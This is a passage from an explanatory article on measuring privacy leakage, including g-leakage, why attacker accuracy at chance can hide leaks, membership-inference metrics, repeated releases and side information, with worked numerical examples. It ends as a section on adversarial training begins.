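An attacker may be satisfied with a nearly correct answer, or may lose money by being wrong. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, describe such goals with a gain function g(w,s), the benefit to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is s. Before the release, the best expected gain is

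max_w Σ_s P(s) · g(w,s),

and after it,

Σ_z max_w Σ_s P(s,z) · g(w,s).

The g-leakage is the ratio of the second quantity to the first, or the difference between them. If the actions are guesses, and a guess scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the first quantity is C and the second is A.

Other gain functions reward a guess that is close to the secret, gets part of it right, or identifies one of its properties. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) also mentions attackers who care more about some values than others, and *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) includes attackers who are penalized for a wrong guess.

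The two income surveys differ in leakage when the attacker gets two guesses. After an even release, the two guesses include the true band with probability 5/6. After a one-sided release, they always include it, because the report rules out one band. Mutual information also differs, at 0.33 bits for the even release and 0.67 bits for the one-sided release, but the gain function shows how an attacker can use the extra information.

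A gain function can also register a leak when accuracy does not improve. Suppose a seller earns 3 euros for each advertisement that reaches a woman and loses 1 euro for each that reaches a man. If 10% of customers are women, advertising to everyone would lose an average of 60 cents per customer, so the seller does best to send nothing. With the voice release, the seller can advertise only to customers with high voices. If women with high voices make up 6% of all customers and men with high voices make up 9%, the seller earns 0.06 × 3 − 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 euros per customer, even though the best guess about every customer's gender is still "male". The ratio is undefined here because the seller's gain without the release is zero, so the developer has to use the difference.

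Alvim and colleagues proved that when gains are never negative, the ratio cannot exceed Σ_z max_s P(z|s), whatever the prior or gain function. The same maximum applies to plain guessing. For the voice release, an attacker whose gains are never negative can gain at most 1.5 times as much with the release as without it. The limit does not apply to the seller, who can lose money. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that β has no equally general guarantee for other kinds of loss.

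Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that mutual information, the leakage based on ordinary entropy, is also a g-leakage, measured as a difference. The corresponding attacker states probabilities instead of naming a value, like the one Makhdoumi and colleagues describe. In a related approach, *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) makes the gain depend on the attacker's probability of guessing correctly and obtains a family of measures that includes maximal leakage.

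A developer who has to name a threat may choose the wrong one. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter, because one release is safer than another for every prior and every gain function. This happens exactly when someone could produce the safer release by scrambling the other without looking at the secret, as the server does when it flips the health app's reports a second time. Gonze and colleagues used this test to compare seven protocols for collecting statistics under local differential privacy. Some protocols that researchers had considered optimal leaked more to every attacker than an alternative did. For other pairs, which protocol was safer depended on the attacker's goal.

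## When does accuracy exactly at chance mean that nothing leaked?

Accuracy at chance proves that nothing leaked if all values of the secret are equally common and the attacker is optimal. The proof is short. If each of k values has probability 1/k, the optimal attacker's accuracy is

A = (1/k) · Σ_z max_s P(z|s).

Suppose A is exactly 1/k, so that the sum of the maxima is 1. For any value s, the probabilities P(z|s) also add up to 1, and none exceeds the maximum for the same release. If one were below the maximum, the maxima would add up to more than 1, so P(z|s) must equal the maximum for every release. This holds for every s, so all k values produce the same distribution of releases, and S and Z are independent.

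The conclusion also holds for populations where the values are not equally common. If women and men are equally likely to produce each release, the attacker learns nothing about gender from a release, whatever the share of women. A developer whose customers are 80% male can therefore test the optimal attacker on equal numbers of women and men, and a score of 50% would show that the release leaks nothing about the actual customers' gender either.

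A score of 80% on the actual customers would not show that nothing leaked. *Quantitative Information Leakage*, a set of lecture slides, states that min-entropy leakage is zero if all secrets produce the same distribution of releases, "but not viceversa". However, if the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors is zero, all secrets do produce the same distribution, and equal priors always reach that maximum, as Braun and colleagues proved.

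### Unequal priors

Suppose a fitness app reports only whether each user is taller than a certain height. Its users are 20% female and 80% male. None of the women and 62.5% of the men are taller than that height.

| | Tall | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Male | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The probability that a user is female is 0 after a report of "tall" and 0.20/0.50 = 40% after "short". The best guess is "male" either way, and it is right for 0.50 + 0.30 = 80% of users. This is chance accuracy, the same as always guessing "male" without the reports. Yet the attacker now knows that every user who reported "tall", half of the total, is male, and the probability that each of the others is female has doubled from 20% to 40%.

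Mutual information accounts for both changes. The entropy is 0.722 bits before the report, then falls to 0 for tall users and rises to 0.971 for short ones, for an average of 0.485 bits. The report has therefore leaked 0.236 bits, about a third of the original entropy.

The two measures differ because of their shapes. If q is the probability of "female", the best guess is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. Plotted against q, this is a V with straight sides that meet at q = 0.5. A release splits the prior into several posteriors whose average is the prior. If they all lie on the same side of the V, the average accuracy doesn't change. In the example, 0% and 40% are both on the left side. Entropy is curved everywhere, so any spread in the posteriors lowers its average. With equal priors, the attacker starts at the point of the V, where any spread also raises accuracy.

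For any number of values, the optimal attacker stays at chance as long as the most common value, s*, remains a best guess after every release. This requires

P(z|s) / P(z|s*) ≤ P(s*) / P(s)

for every release z and every other value s. With an 80/20 prior, a release can be up to four times as likely to come from a woman as from a man without improving the attacker's accuracy. If 1% of people have a disease, a release can be 99 times as likely to come from someone who has it. Only when all values are equally common does the limit become 1 for every value, which rules out any difference.

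For a secret with two values, we can calculate the largest leak possible when accuracy is exactly at chance. Let p be the share of the rarer value and h(p) the entropy of the prior. The posterior probability of the rarer value must stay between 0 and 0.5. In that range, the entropy is at least twice the posterior, so the average entropy after the release is at least 2p and the leak is at most h(p) − 2p. The leak reaches this maximum when the posterior is always either 0 or 0.5.

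| Prior | Largest likelihood ratio | Largest leak | Share of the entropy | People known for certain to have the common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 0.171 bits | 18% | 20% |
| 70/30 | 2.3 | 0.281 bits | 32% | 40% |
| 80/20 | 4 | 0.322 bits | 45% | 60% |
| 90/10 | 9 | 0.269 bits | 57% | 80% |
| 99/1 | 99 | 0.061 bits | 75% | 98% |

Researchers still treat such scores as evidence of protection. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) adds noise to statistics and model parameters computed from personal records, and tests the result with an attacker who knows the prior. In one heart disease dataset, where sex was the secret, 70% of patients had the more common value. At the strictest privacy settings the attack's accuracy was near 70%, which the paper counts as "confirming effective privacy protection". That score alone is compatible with a leak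 of up to 0.281 bits. The paper's better evidence is a repeat of the test on equal numbers of women and men, and a mathematical guarantee for its method. The gender attack on recordings altered by PASS raises the same doubt about what the score shows, because it scored 79.9% on a dataset that is 80% male.

The Abowd reconstruction attack tried to recover individual census records. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) compares it with a rule that assigns everyone the majority race or ethnicity, and concludes that by that standard the attack "demonstrated no vulnerability whatsoever". The comparison is a fair test of overall accuracy. But the rule is wrong about everyone outside the majority, so an attack could identify many of those people correctly and still score no higher than the rule, if it made as many additional mistakes about the majority.

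### Balanced accuracy and the ROC curve

One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each value of the secret. Suppose the attacker in the height example answers "female" for every short user. These answers are right for 100% of women and 62.5% of men, so the balanced accuracy is 81.25%. Their ordinary accuracy is only 0.20 + 0.50 = 70%, ten points below chance.

The ROC curve applies to attackers who give each person a score, such as the estimated probability of being female, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Everyone who scores above a chosen threshold is labelled "female". For each threshold, the curve plots the share of women labelled "female" against the share of men labelled "female". The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen woman has a higher score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counted as half. An attacker who ignores the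 release gets an area of 0.5.

In the height example, every woman scores 0.4. A randomly chosen man is tall with probability 0.625. If he is tall, he scores 0 and the woman ranks higher. Otherwise he also scores 0.4 and they tie. The area is therefore 0.625 + 0.375/2 = 0.8125. This area equals the balanced accuracy here because the app sends only two different reports.

With either metric, the theorem for equal priors holds again. Balanced accuracy gives every value equal weight, so nothing leaked if the highest balanced accuracy any attacker can reach is 1/k. For two values, an area under the ROC curve of 1/2 also means that nothing leaked, provided the attacker scores people by their true posterior. That attacker's curve never falls below the diagonal, and it matches the diagonal only if releases have the same distribution for women and men.

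However, the attacker has to optimize the metric that the developer reports. In the height example, the attacker who maximizes ordinary accuracy always answers "male", which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A developer who trains a classifier for accuracy on unbalanced data and then calculates its balanced accuracy can therefore miss the leak completely. The developer can avoid this by training on balanced data, giving mistakes about women more weight, or using the classifier's scores instead of its final answers.

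Mehnaz and colleagues recommend two further metrics for attacks on yes-or-no attributes. The G-mean is the square root of the product of the two success rates, and blind guessing cannot raise it above 0.5. For the attacker who calls every short user female, it is √(1 × 0.625) ≈ 0.79. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between guesses and true values. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.5 in the same example. If the attacker sometimes gives each answer, the coefficient is zero exactly when the guesses are independent of the secret, whatever the prior. Mehnaz and colleagues warn against relying only on the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" guesses that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found. If 80% of people have the attribute, always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.89.

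### Other questions about the secret

An attacker may want to know only part of the secret, or something that follows from it. Suppose 40% of a bank's customers have low incomes, 30% middle and 30% high. An app confirms a low income for a quarter of the low earners and sends a blank for everyone else. After a blank, all three bands are equally likely, so "low" is always a best guess, and it is right 40% of the time with or without the app. But the app does help an attacker who only wants to know whether a customer's income is low. Without it, the best answer is always "not low", which is right 60% of the time. With it, the attacker can answer "low" for the 10% of customers it confirms and "not low" for the rest, which is right 70% of the time.

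Issa and colleagues give a condition that rules out such gains. A single value of the secret must have a posterior probability of at least one half after every release. For any fact that the secret determines, the answer implied by that value is then also at least 50% likely. That answer remains the attacker's best guess, so the release doesn't make guesses about the fact more accurate. The release and the secret can still be dependent. The height example meets the condition, since the probability of "male" never falls below 60%.

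Accuracy at chance can hide a larger leak when the secret has more possible values. Suppose half of a company's employees are healthy and the other half have one of 99 equally common diagnoses. A record system names one diagnosis for each employee. It gives the true diagnosis if the employee is ill and a random one if not. Whichever diagnosis it names, the employee is healthy with probability one half and has that diagnosis with probability one half. An attacker who sees the record therefore can't do better than guessing "healthy" every time, which is right half the time with or without the record.

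The system has nevertheless ruled out 98 of the 100 possibilities for every employee. The probability that an employee has the named diagnosis has risen from 0.5% to 50%. Uncertainty has fallen from 4.31 bits to 1 bit, so 3.31 bits have leaked. By Issa and colleagues' result, the attacker doesn't get more accurate even at guessing whether the employee has the named diagnosis, because "no" is still a best guess.

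*Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) shows that designers can always find such a release when one value is common enough. In the paper's setting, at most k secrets can lead to the same output. If the most common secret has a prior probability of at least 1/k, some design has a min-entropy leakage of exactly zero. The record system is an example with k = 2. The paper notes that this does not contradict Shannon's theory of perfect secrecy, because min-entropy does not capture the whole distribution. It also extends the result to attackers with several guesses when the prior is skewed enough.

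Issa and colleagues' condition covers only facts that the secret determines completely. Suppose each ill employee's next appointment is at one of 99 specialist clinics, depending on the diagnosis, and each healthy employee's is at one of 99 general clinics, chosen at random. Before the system names a diagnosis, all 198 clinics are equally likely, so an attacker guesses right 0.5% of the time. Afterward, the attacker guesses the matching specialist clinic and is right 50% of the time.

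This 99-fold improvement is the largest possible for any fact that depends on the secret, even a partly random one. Its logarithm, 6.6 bits, is the maximal leakage. Because Issa and colleagues include partly random facts, their measure is zero only if the secret and the release are independent.

### Attackers who are not optimal

Even with equal priors, chance accuracy can be misleading if the attacker is not optimal. Suppose a classifier sorts people into five equally common levels of seniority. It recognises ordinary employees correctly, but calls managers "directors", directors "vice presidents", vice presidents "executives" and executives "managers". Its accuracy is 20%, exactly chance. But each answer corresponds to a single true level, so anyone who learns the pattern from a few people whose level they know can infer everyone else's. The answers therefore carry all log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits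 of information about seniority.

Tiwari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination*, discuss an online advertising system that predicts attributes such as seniority on a person's own device and sends advertisers a randomised version of the prediction. They argue that an inaccurate model can help privacy because the advertiser sees only a poor prediction. But they caution that "accuracy alone bounds nothing", since a model that is wrong in a fixed pattern leaks everything.

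They calculate the leak for a model that is 60% accurate on five levels and spreads its errors evenly over the other four. The remaining uncertainty about the level is h(0.6) + 0.4 · log₂ 4 = 0.97 + 0.80 = 1.77 bits, so the prediction leaks 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits. Randomising the prediction lowers the leak to 0.36 or 0.19 bits, depending on the privacy setting. If the levels are equally common, Fano's inequality shows that any 60%-accurate prediction leaks at least 0.55 bits before randomisation. A model that gets three levels right and always swaps the other two is also 60% accurate, but it leaks all 2.32 bits.

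Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend calculating mutual information from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true value receives each prediction. Someone with this table can also correct an attacker's answers by replacing each one with the true value that most often goes with it. With the seniority classifier, this raises accuracy from 20% to 100%.

Patterns of this kind can reach chance accuracy only if the secret has three or more values. With two equally common values, an accuracy of exactly 50% means that the classifier answers "female" equally often for women and for men, so its answers are independent of gender. Its scores may still depend on gender. Suppose the classifier gives half the men the lowest scores and the other half the highest, with all the women in between. A randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man half the time, so the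 area under the ROC curve is exactly 0.5, even though the scores separate women from men perfectly. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* equates an area of 0.5 with "perfect privacy" in a membership test that scores records by how well a model fits them, which would be correct only if no other way of scoring the records could do better.

Even a confusion matrix with no pattern shows only that the classifier's answers carry no information about the attribute. The release itself may still reveal the attribute, because a classifier that ignores the release would also produce a matrix with no pattern.

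### Scoring one answer at a time

A developer can also measure accuracy on the wrong unit. Suppose a health survey has ten yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally common for each and the answers unrelated to one another. Before sending someone's answers to the server, the app tosses a single coin. On heads it sends the answers unchanged, and on tails it reverses each one.

For any one question, the answer the server receives is true half the time. No attacker can do better than 50% on it, and by the theorem for equal priors, each answer on its own is independent of what the app sent. But only two complete sets of answers are possible, the one the app sent and the same set with every answer reversed. An attacker can guess all ten correctly with probability 1/2, compared with 1/1,024 beforehand, and is certain to succeed with two attempts. The app has leaked nine of the ten bits. An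 attacker who knows one answer, for example that the person smokes, can work out the other nine. The attacker can also tell with certainty whether any two answers are the same.

Issa and colleagues use a string of random bits treated in this way to criticise measures based on an attacker's average error. By that standard the scheme is the best possible, since the attacker gets half the bits wrong on average and no scheme can force more errors than that. They add that the expected number of guesses an attacker needs can also make an obviously insecure system look safe. Smith explains that this number can be huge even if the first guess has a good chance of being right.

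Scoring only complete records can also mislead in the other direction. If the app instead reversed each answer independently with probability 0.25, an attacker would get all ten right only 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time, but each one right 75% of the time. *Taipan* (2026), which studies attacks that infer several sensitive attributes of each person in a network, therefore reports both the average share of attributes that the attack gets wrong and the share of people for whom it gets every attribute right. The paper warns that a low second score doesn't rule out substantial partial leakage.

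### When the attacker is already nearly certain

Chance accuracy depends on what the attacker knows about each person, so the attacker may not start from equal priors even if the dataset has equal numbers of each value. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can see a person's features and tries to infer a private label, such as whether the person bought a product after clicking on an advertisement. The paper compares the attacker's accuracy with and without access to a protected version of the label.

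Randomised response protects a private label by reversing it with a fixed probability π. Let η be the probability of "yes" given the person's features, and suppose it is below one half. Without the report, the attacker guesses "no" and is wrong with probability η. After a report of "yes", the true label is more likely to be "yes" only if η(1 − π) exceeds (1 − η)π, which simplifies to η > π. The attacker then does best to believe every report and is wrong with probability π, so the gain in accuracy is η − π. If η is at most π, the attacker guesses "no" regardless of the report, and the gain is exactly zero. By symmetry, the gain is also zero for people whose probability of "yes" is at least 1 − π.

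A parameter ε usually expresses the strength of the protection, with π = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, randomised response reverses 27% of labels, so the attacker's guess does not improve for anyone whose label was already more than 73% certain. On one of their datasets, Busa-Fekete and colleagues calculated an average gain of 0.00095, or about one additional correct guess per thousand people. The worst-case limit for this setting, which does not depend on the data, is 0.46.

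The reports can contain a lot of information even though the gain in accuracy is tiny. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also measure how far a report shifts the odds of "yes" against "no". With randomised response, a report always multiplies or divides these odds by e^ε, no matter how certain the attacker was beforehand. At ε = 5, the mechanism reverses only 0.67% of labels. If 0.5% of people with certain features buy the product, a report of "yes" raises the probability of a purchase from 0.5% to 43%. The attacker's best guess is still "no", so the gain in accuracy is zero.

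The change in odds can also show differences between protection methods that the gain in accuracy doesn't show. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared randomised response with a method that sorts people at random into groups and publishes only the share of "yes" labels in each. On two very unbalanced datasets, the gains in accuracy were similar, but the grouping method produced many extreme changes in the odds. Suppose 1% of labels are "yes", the features don't help predict them, and each group has eight people. About 92% of groups then contain no "yes", so the published share of zero reveals every member's label. In most of the other groups, exactly one person is a "yes", so the probability for each member rises from 1% to 12.5%. An attacker who guesses "no" for everyone would be right 99% of the time, and using the published shares would add only about one correct guess per billion.

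## What can small or combined leaks reveal?

If an attribute is evenly split and the optimal attacker is right 51% of the time, something has leaked, but very different leaks can produce that accuracy. Suppose there are two health apps, and half of each app's users have a certain condition. The noisy app reports the truth about each user with probability 0.51 and the opposite otherwise. The disclosing app reports the truth for a random 2% of users and sends a blank for everyone else. An attacker who reads the disclosing app's messages is right about those 2% and about half of the others, so the accuracy is also 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%.

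The noisy app moves the attacker's estimate for every user from 50% to 51% or 49%, which would rarely change a decision about anyone. The disclosing app reveals the attribute with certainty for 2% of users and nothing about the rest. Advantage, min-entropy leakage and Bayes security are the same for both apps, because for two equally common values all three depend only on the optimal attacker's accuracy. Mutual information is about 70 times higher for the disclosing app, which leaks 0.02 bits, than for the noisy app, which leaks 1 − h(0.49) ≈ 0.0003 bits.

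### The range of leaks behind one accuracy

The two apps are the extreme cases. For an evenly split yes-or-no attribute, if the optimal attacker's error rate is e, then

1 − h(e) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ 1 − 2e.

To see why, let e_z be the probability that the attacker's guess is wrong after release z. The remaining entropy is then h(e_z), and e is the average of e_z over all releases. Between 0 and ½, the graph of h is a concave curve that rises from 0 to 1. An average of points on a concave curve lies on or below it, so the average remaining entropy is at most h(e). The curve also lies on or above the straight line joining its ends, which has height 2e_z at e_z, so the average is at least 2e. Subtracting both limits from the original 1 bit gives the range.

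The lower limit on the leak is Fano's inequality for two values. Several people discovered the upper limit. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) credits Kovalevskij, while *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) names Hellman and Raviv, among others.

A release leaks the least if it leaves the attacker equally unsure about everyone, as the noisy app does. It leaks the most if it makes the attacker certain about some people and no wiser about the rest, as the disclosing app does.

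| Optimal accuracy | Smallest possible leak | Largest possible leak | People fully exposed at the largest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 0.02 bits | 2% |
| 56% | 0.010 bits | 0.12 bits | 12% |
| 63% | 0.049 bits | 0.26 bits | 26% |

The relative uncertainty about a leak's size is greatest when guessing accuracy is near chance, which is where developers most want reassurance. At 63% accuracy, the largest possible leak is about five times the smallest, and at 51% it is about 70 times the smallest.

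### Averages and exposed individuals

The same problem arises in research on membership inference. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone.

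Carlini and colleagues also showed that a real attack's overall accuracy was misleading. The attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low, meaning that the model predicts its label well. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. The attack could therefore reliably rule out membership for some images, but could not reliably confirm it.

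One proposed measure of membership inference is an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of training-set members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags no more than one non-member in a thousand. By this measure, the loss-based attack scored 0%.

The same measure distinguishes the two health apps if "has the condition" counts as the positive answer. With the noisy app, users with the condition are only 1.04 times as likely to get a "yes" as users without it. An attacker who can tolerate wrongly flagging 0.1% of users without the condition can therefore identify only 0.104% of users with it. With the disclosing app, the attacker can identify 2% of users with the condition and wrongly flag no one.

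By 2026, evaluations of membership inference routinely included the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) argues that average accuracy weights false positives and missed members equally, although false positives make an attack unreliable and missed members usually matter less. *DIME* (2026), which attacks image-generating models, reports the true-positive rate at 1% false positives alongside average measures. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) sets the limit at 0.1%. It also adds a measure that limits missed members instead, for tasks such as copyright enforcement, where missing a member is the more serious mistake.

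But the true-positive rate is still an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "defence" that announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and protects everyone else's perfectly. In a dataset of 50,000 records, no attack on this defence could have a true-positive rate more than 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Adding more records would shrink that gap further, even though the person it exposes has no privacy at all.

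Aerni and colleagues measured how uneven the risk is using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of a standard set of 50,000 images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a strong attack identified 4% of members overall, but it detected membership 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable image. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found the same pattern in seven medical datasets. They trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets of patients and measured how well an attacker could distinguish models trained with a given record from models trained without it. Overall, the attacks did little better than random guessing, yet they were highly successful against a small subset of patients in every dataset. Measuring the overall true-positive rate at a false-positive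 rate of one in 10,000 did not reveal these patients either.

The number of exposed people depended on the model. In a set of skin images, no record had an individual area under the ROC curve of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large pre-trained network. The risk also differed between groups. In emergency-department records, the share of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues want audits to report attack success for each person.

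Such individual scores can overstate exposure. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training all the models on overlapping parts of one dataset makes them more alike than models trained on fresh data would be, so attacks look stronger than they are. Knolle and colleagues trained their models on random halves of their datasets, which overlap in this way. If the choice of training data caused all the variation between models, the simplest correction would lower an area of 0.95 to about 0.88. Some patients would still be much more exposed than the average suggests, but fewer would count as almost fully exposed.

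Jälkö and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of calculating the overall rate, which saves computing time by pooling many people's scores and applying a single threshold. The pooled false-positive rate can then be 1% even when the rate is 10% for a tenth of the people and zero for everyone else. In their experiments, pooling exaggerated the average true-positive rate. The error largely disappeared when they rescaled each person's scores so that the scores from models trained without that person had the same average and spread for everyone.

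Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, object that even a low false-positive rate can make an attack look more dangerous than it is, because members are usually a small minority. If a share p of the people under attack are members, the probability that an accusation is correct is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR),

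where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues set p at 10% and require this probability to be at least 95%. The attack that found 4% of images at 0.1% false positives would reach only 82%, so nearly one accusation in five would be wrong. For the most vulnerable image, though, the same formula gives 99%. The objection is sound for the average record and fails for the people whom the average hides. And an attacker whose estimate rises from 10% to 82% has learned a good deal, even if a person could still plausibly deny it.

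Tests of attribute inference have begun to change in the same way. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* gives each guess a confidence score, then measures how often the guesses above a given threshold are right and what share of people they cover. In over a quarter of the attacks tested, this approach found a risk where the older one, which measures accuracy across everyone, found none.

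The paper also describes a later analysis of the census reconstruction attack, which had predicted race or ethnicity no better than guessing each block's majority. In 2023, Abowd and colleagues excluded everyone who belonged to that majority and could then predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or about 900,000 people in 2010.

### Limits on every released value

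Another answer to averaging is to measure the leak separately for each value that the attacker might see, and to limit the largest one. Zamani, Daei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Point-wise Privacy Leakage*, justify this on the ground that under an average limit, some released values may leak more than the chosen threshold. They require the distance between posterior and prior to stay small after every release. Their distance is

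χ² = Σ_s (P(s|z) − P(s))² / P(s).

For the noisy app, it is 0.0004 after every report. For the disclosing app, it is 0 after a blank and 1 after a disclosure, which averages 0.02. A limit of 0.05 on the average would allow both apps, but the same limit on every release would rule out the disclosing one.

Zamani and colleagues also limit how many values of the secret may change in probability after any one release. A medical summary, for instance, might be allowed to affect the probabilities of only a few diagnoses. The limit has to be at least two, because probabilities add up to 1, so one can't change alone.

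Other papers use pointwise maximal leakage, a version of maximal leakage calculated for each released value. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) and *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) both justify it by arguing that an average can badly underestimate the risk when a revealing output is rare.

The drop in entropy is not a reliable measure of how much a single output leaks. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* gives an example with three possible secrets, which have probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If a program's output rules out the first, the other two become equally likely, and the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1. By this measure, the attacker has lost a third of a bit by learning that the most probable secret is wrong. The paper avoids this problem by scoring the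 attacker's beliefs before and after the output against the same updated probabilities. When the penalty for a belief is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, the average penalty falls from 4 bits to 1, so the output has leaked 3 bits. This is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior.

### Repeated releases

A small leak can grow if an app reports the same secret again and again. Suppose the noisy app sends 10,000 reports about one user, with fresh noise each time. The attacker counts the answers and believes the majority. On average 5,100 reports are true, with a standard deviation of

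√(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 50.

The majority is wrong only if there are fewer than 5,000 true reports, a threshold two standard deviations below the average. This has about a 2.3% chance of happening, so the attacker is right almost 98% of the time.

Each true report multiplies the attacker's odds on the correct value by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, and each false report divides them by the same factor. For a typical user, true reports outnumber false ones by 200, which turns even odds into about 3,000 to 1. Applying the range derived above to an error rate of 2.3% shows that the reports together leak between 0.84 and 0.95 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

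The disclosing app needs far fewer repetitions, if it chooses anew each time whether to disclose.

| Independent releases | Accuracy, noisy app | Accuracy, disclosing app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 93.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

After 100 messages, the disclosing app has revealed the truth about 87% of its users. Mutual information gives some warning of this difference between the two apps, but the accuracy of a single release does not. When the noise is independent, several releases together leak at most the sum of their separate leaks. A hundred reports from the noisy app therefore leak at most 0.03 bits, while the sum for the disclosing app is 2 bits, more than enough to expose everyone. A developer should measure everything the attacker can collect, as Chatzikokolakis and colleagues do by treating a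 whole sequence of observations as one release.

Reusing the same noise stops the attacker from averaging it away. If the noisy app tosses its coin once, stores the answer and sends it 10,000 times, the later copies depend on the secret only through the first. By the data processing inequality, they add no information about the secret, so the attacker's accuracy stays at 51%.

Tiwari and colleagues use stored noise for the randomised labels in their advertising system. They also consider a malicious model that could leak other information by changing its labels. Because the system sends at most one set of labels per website per week and adds the noise outside the model, they prove that such a model leaks no more than about 5.3 bits per site per week at their middle privacy setting. At that rate, sending an 18-bit browser fingerprint would take more than three weeks.

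Stored noise also has weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues note that the Safari browser may delete the stored secret after seven days, and the system would then draw new noise. The true answer may also change. If an app stores one report for "healthy" and another for "ill", a switch between them reveals that the user's condition has changed. An app also should not reuse one coin for different questions, as the ten-question survey app did, because an attacker can then compare the answers.

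### Side information

Some releases reveal nothing until an attacker combines them with another fact. Suppose a clinic tests married couples for a gene variant that half of all people carry, and that the two results in a couple are unrelated. It releases only whether the results differ. Let S be 1 if the wife carries the variant and 0 if not, and let K be the same for her husband. The release is

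Z = S ⊕ K,

where ⊕, "exclusive or", gives 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ.

Whether or not the wife is a carrier, her husband's result is equally likely to match hers or to differ. Z therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and I(S;Z) = 0. An outsider can't guess her result with better than 50% accuracy, and any other measure of leakage would also show none. But if her husband knows his own result, he can use Z to work out hers with certainty.

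Conditional mutual information measures what a release adds for someone who already knows K:

I(S;Z|K) = H(S|K) − H(S|Z,K).

The first term is the average uncertainty about S for a person who knows K, and the second is what remains once that person has also seen Z. In the example they are 1 bit and 0 bits, so the release leaks 1 bit to the husband. What the two pieces reveal together is

I(S;Z,K) = I(S;K) + I(S;Z|K),

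here 0 + 1. If the clinic gave Z to one company and K to another, a separate test of each release would find no leak, and the two companies could still recover the secret by sharing their data.

An attacker who already knows more can also learn less from a release. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* gives the example of a population in which 98% of construction workers are men. A release that disclosed only a person's occupation would reveal a lot about their sex to a stranger. A neighbour who already knew the occupation would learn nothing, so the mutual information conditional on occupation would be zero. Neither the conditional nor the unconditional mutual information limits the other, so I(S;Z) = 0 guarantees protection only against attackers who start with no more than the prior.

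No developer can list everything attackers might know. In a well-known example by Cynthia Dwork, an inventor of differential privacy, someone knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Published height statistics then reveal Gross's height, even if she was never measured for them. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* follows the principle Dwork drew from such cases, that a dataset does not violate the privacy of someone whose data it doesn't contain. Its baseline is the best prediction anyone could make about a person from the original data without that person's record, and it counts only an attack's improvement over that baseline as a loss of privacy.

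## What happens when a new attacker is trained?

Running the optimal attacker requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real recordings or tweets, so developers train a classifier instead. Many protection methods already use such a classifier during training to find what still needs removing. Several research groups have trained a second classifier on the finished releases, and it often recovered an attribute that the first could no longer detect.

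### How adversarial training works

Suppose a company wants to turn tweets into vectors (lists of numbers) that reveal the writer's mood but not the writer's gender. Adversarial training uses three neural networks. An encoder h turns each tweet x into a vector h(x), which is the release. A task classifier c predicts the mood y from that vector, and a built-in adversary predicts the gender s from the same vector. Training repeats three steps many times:

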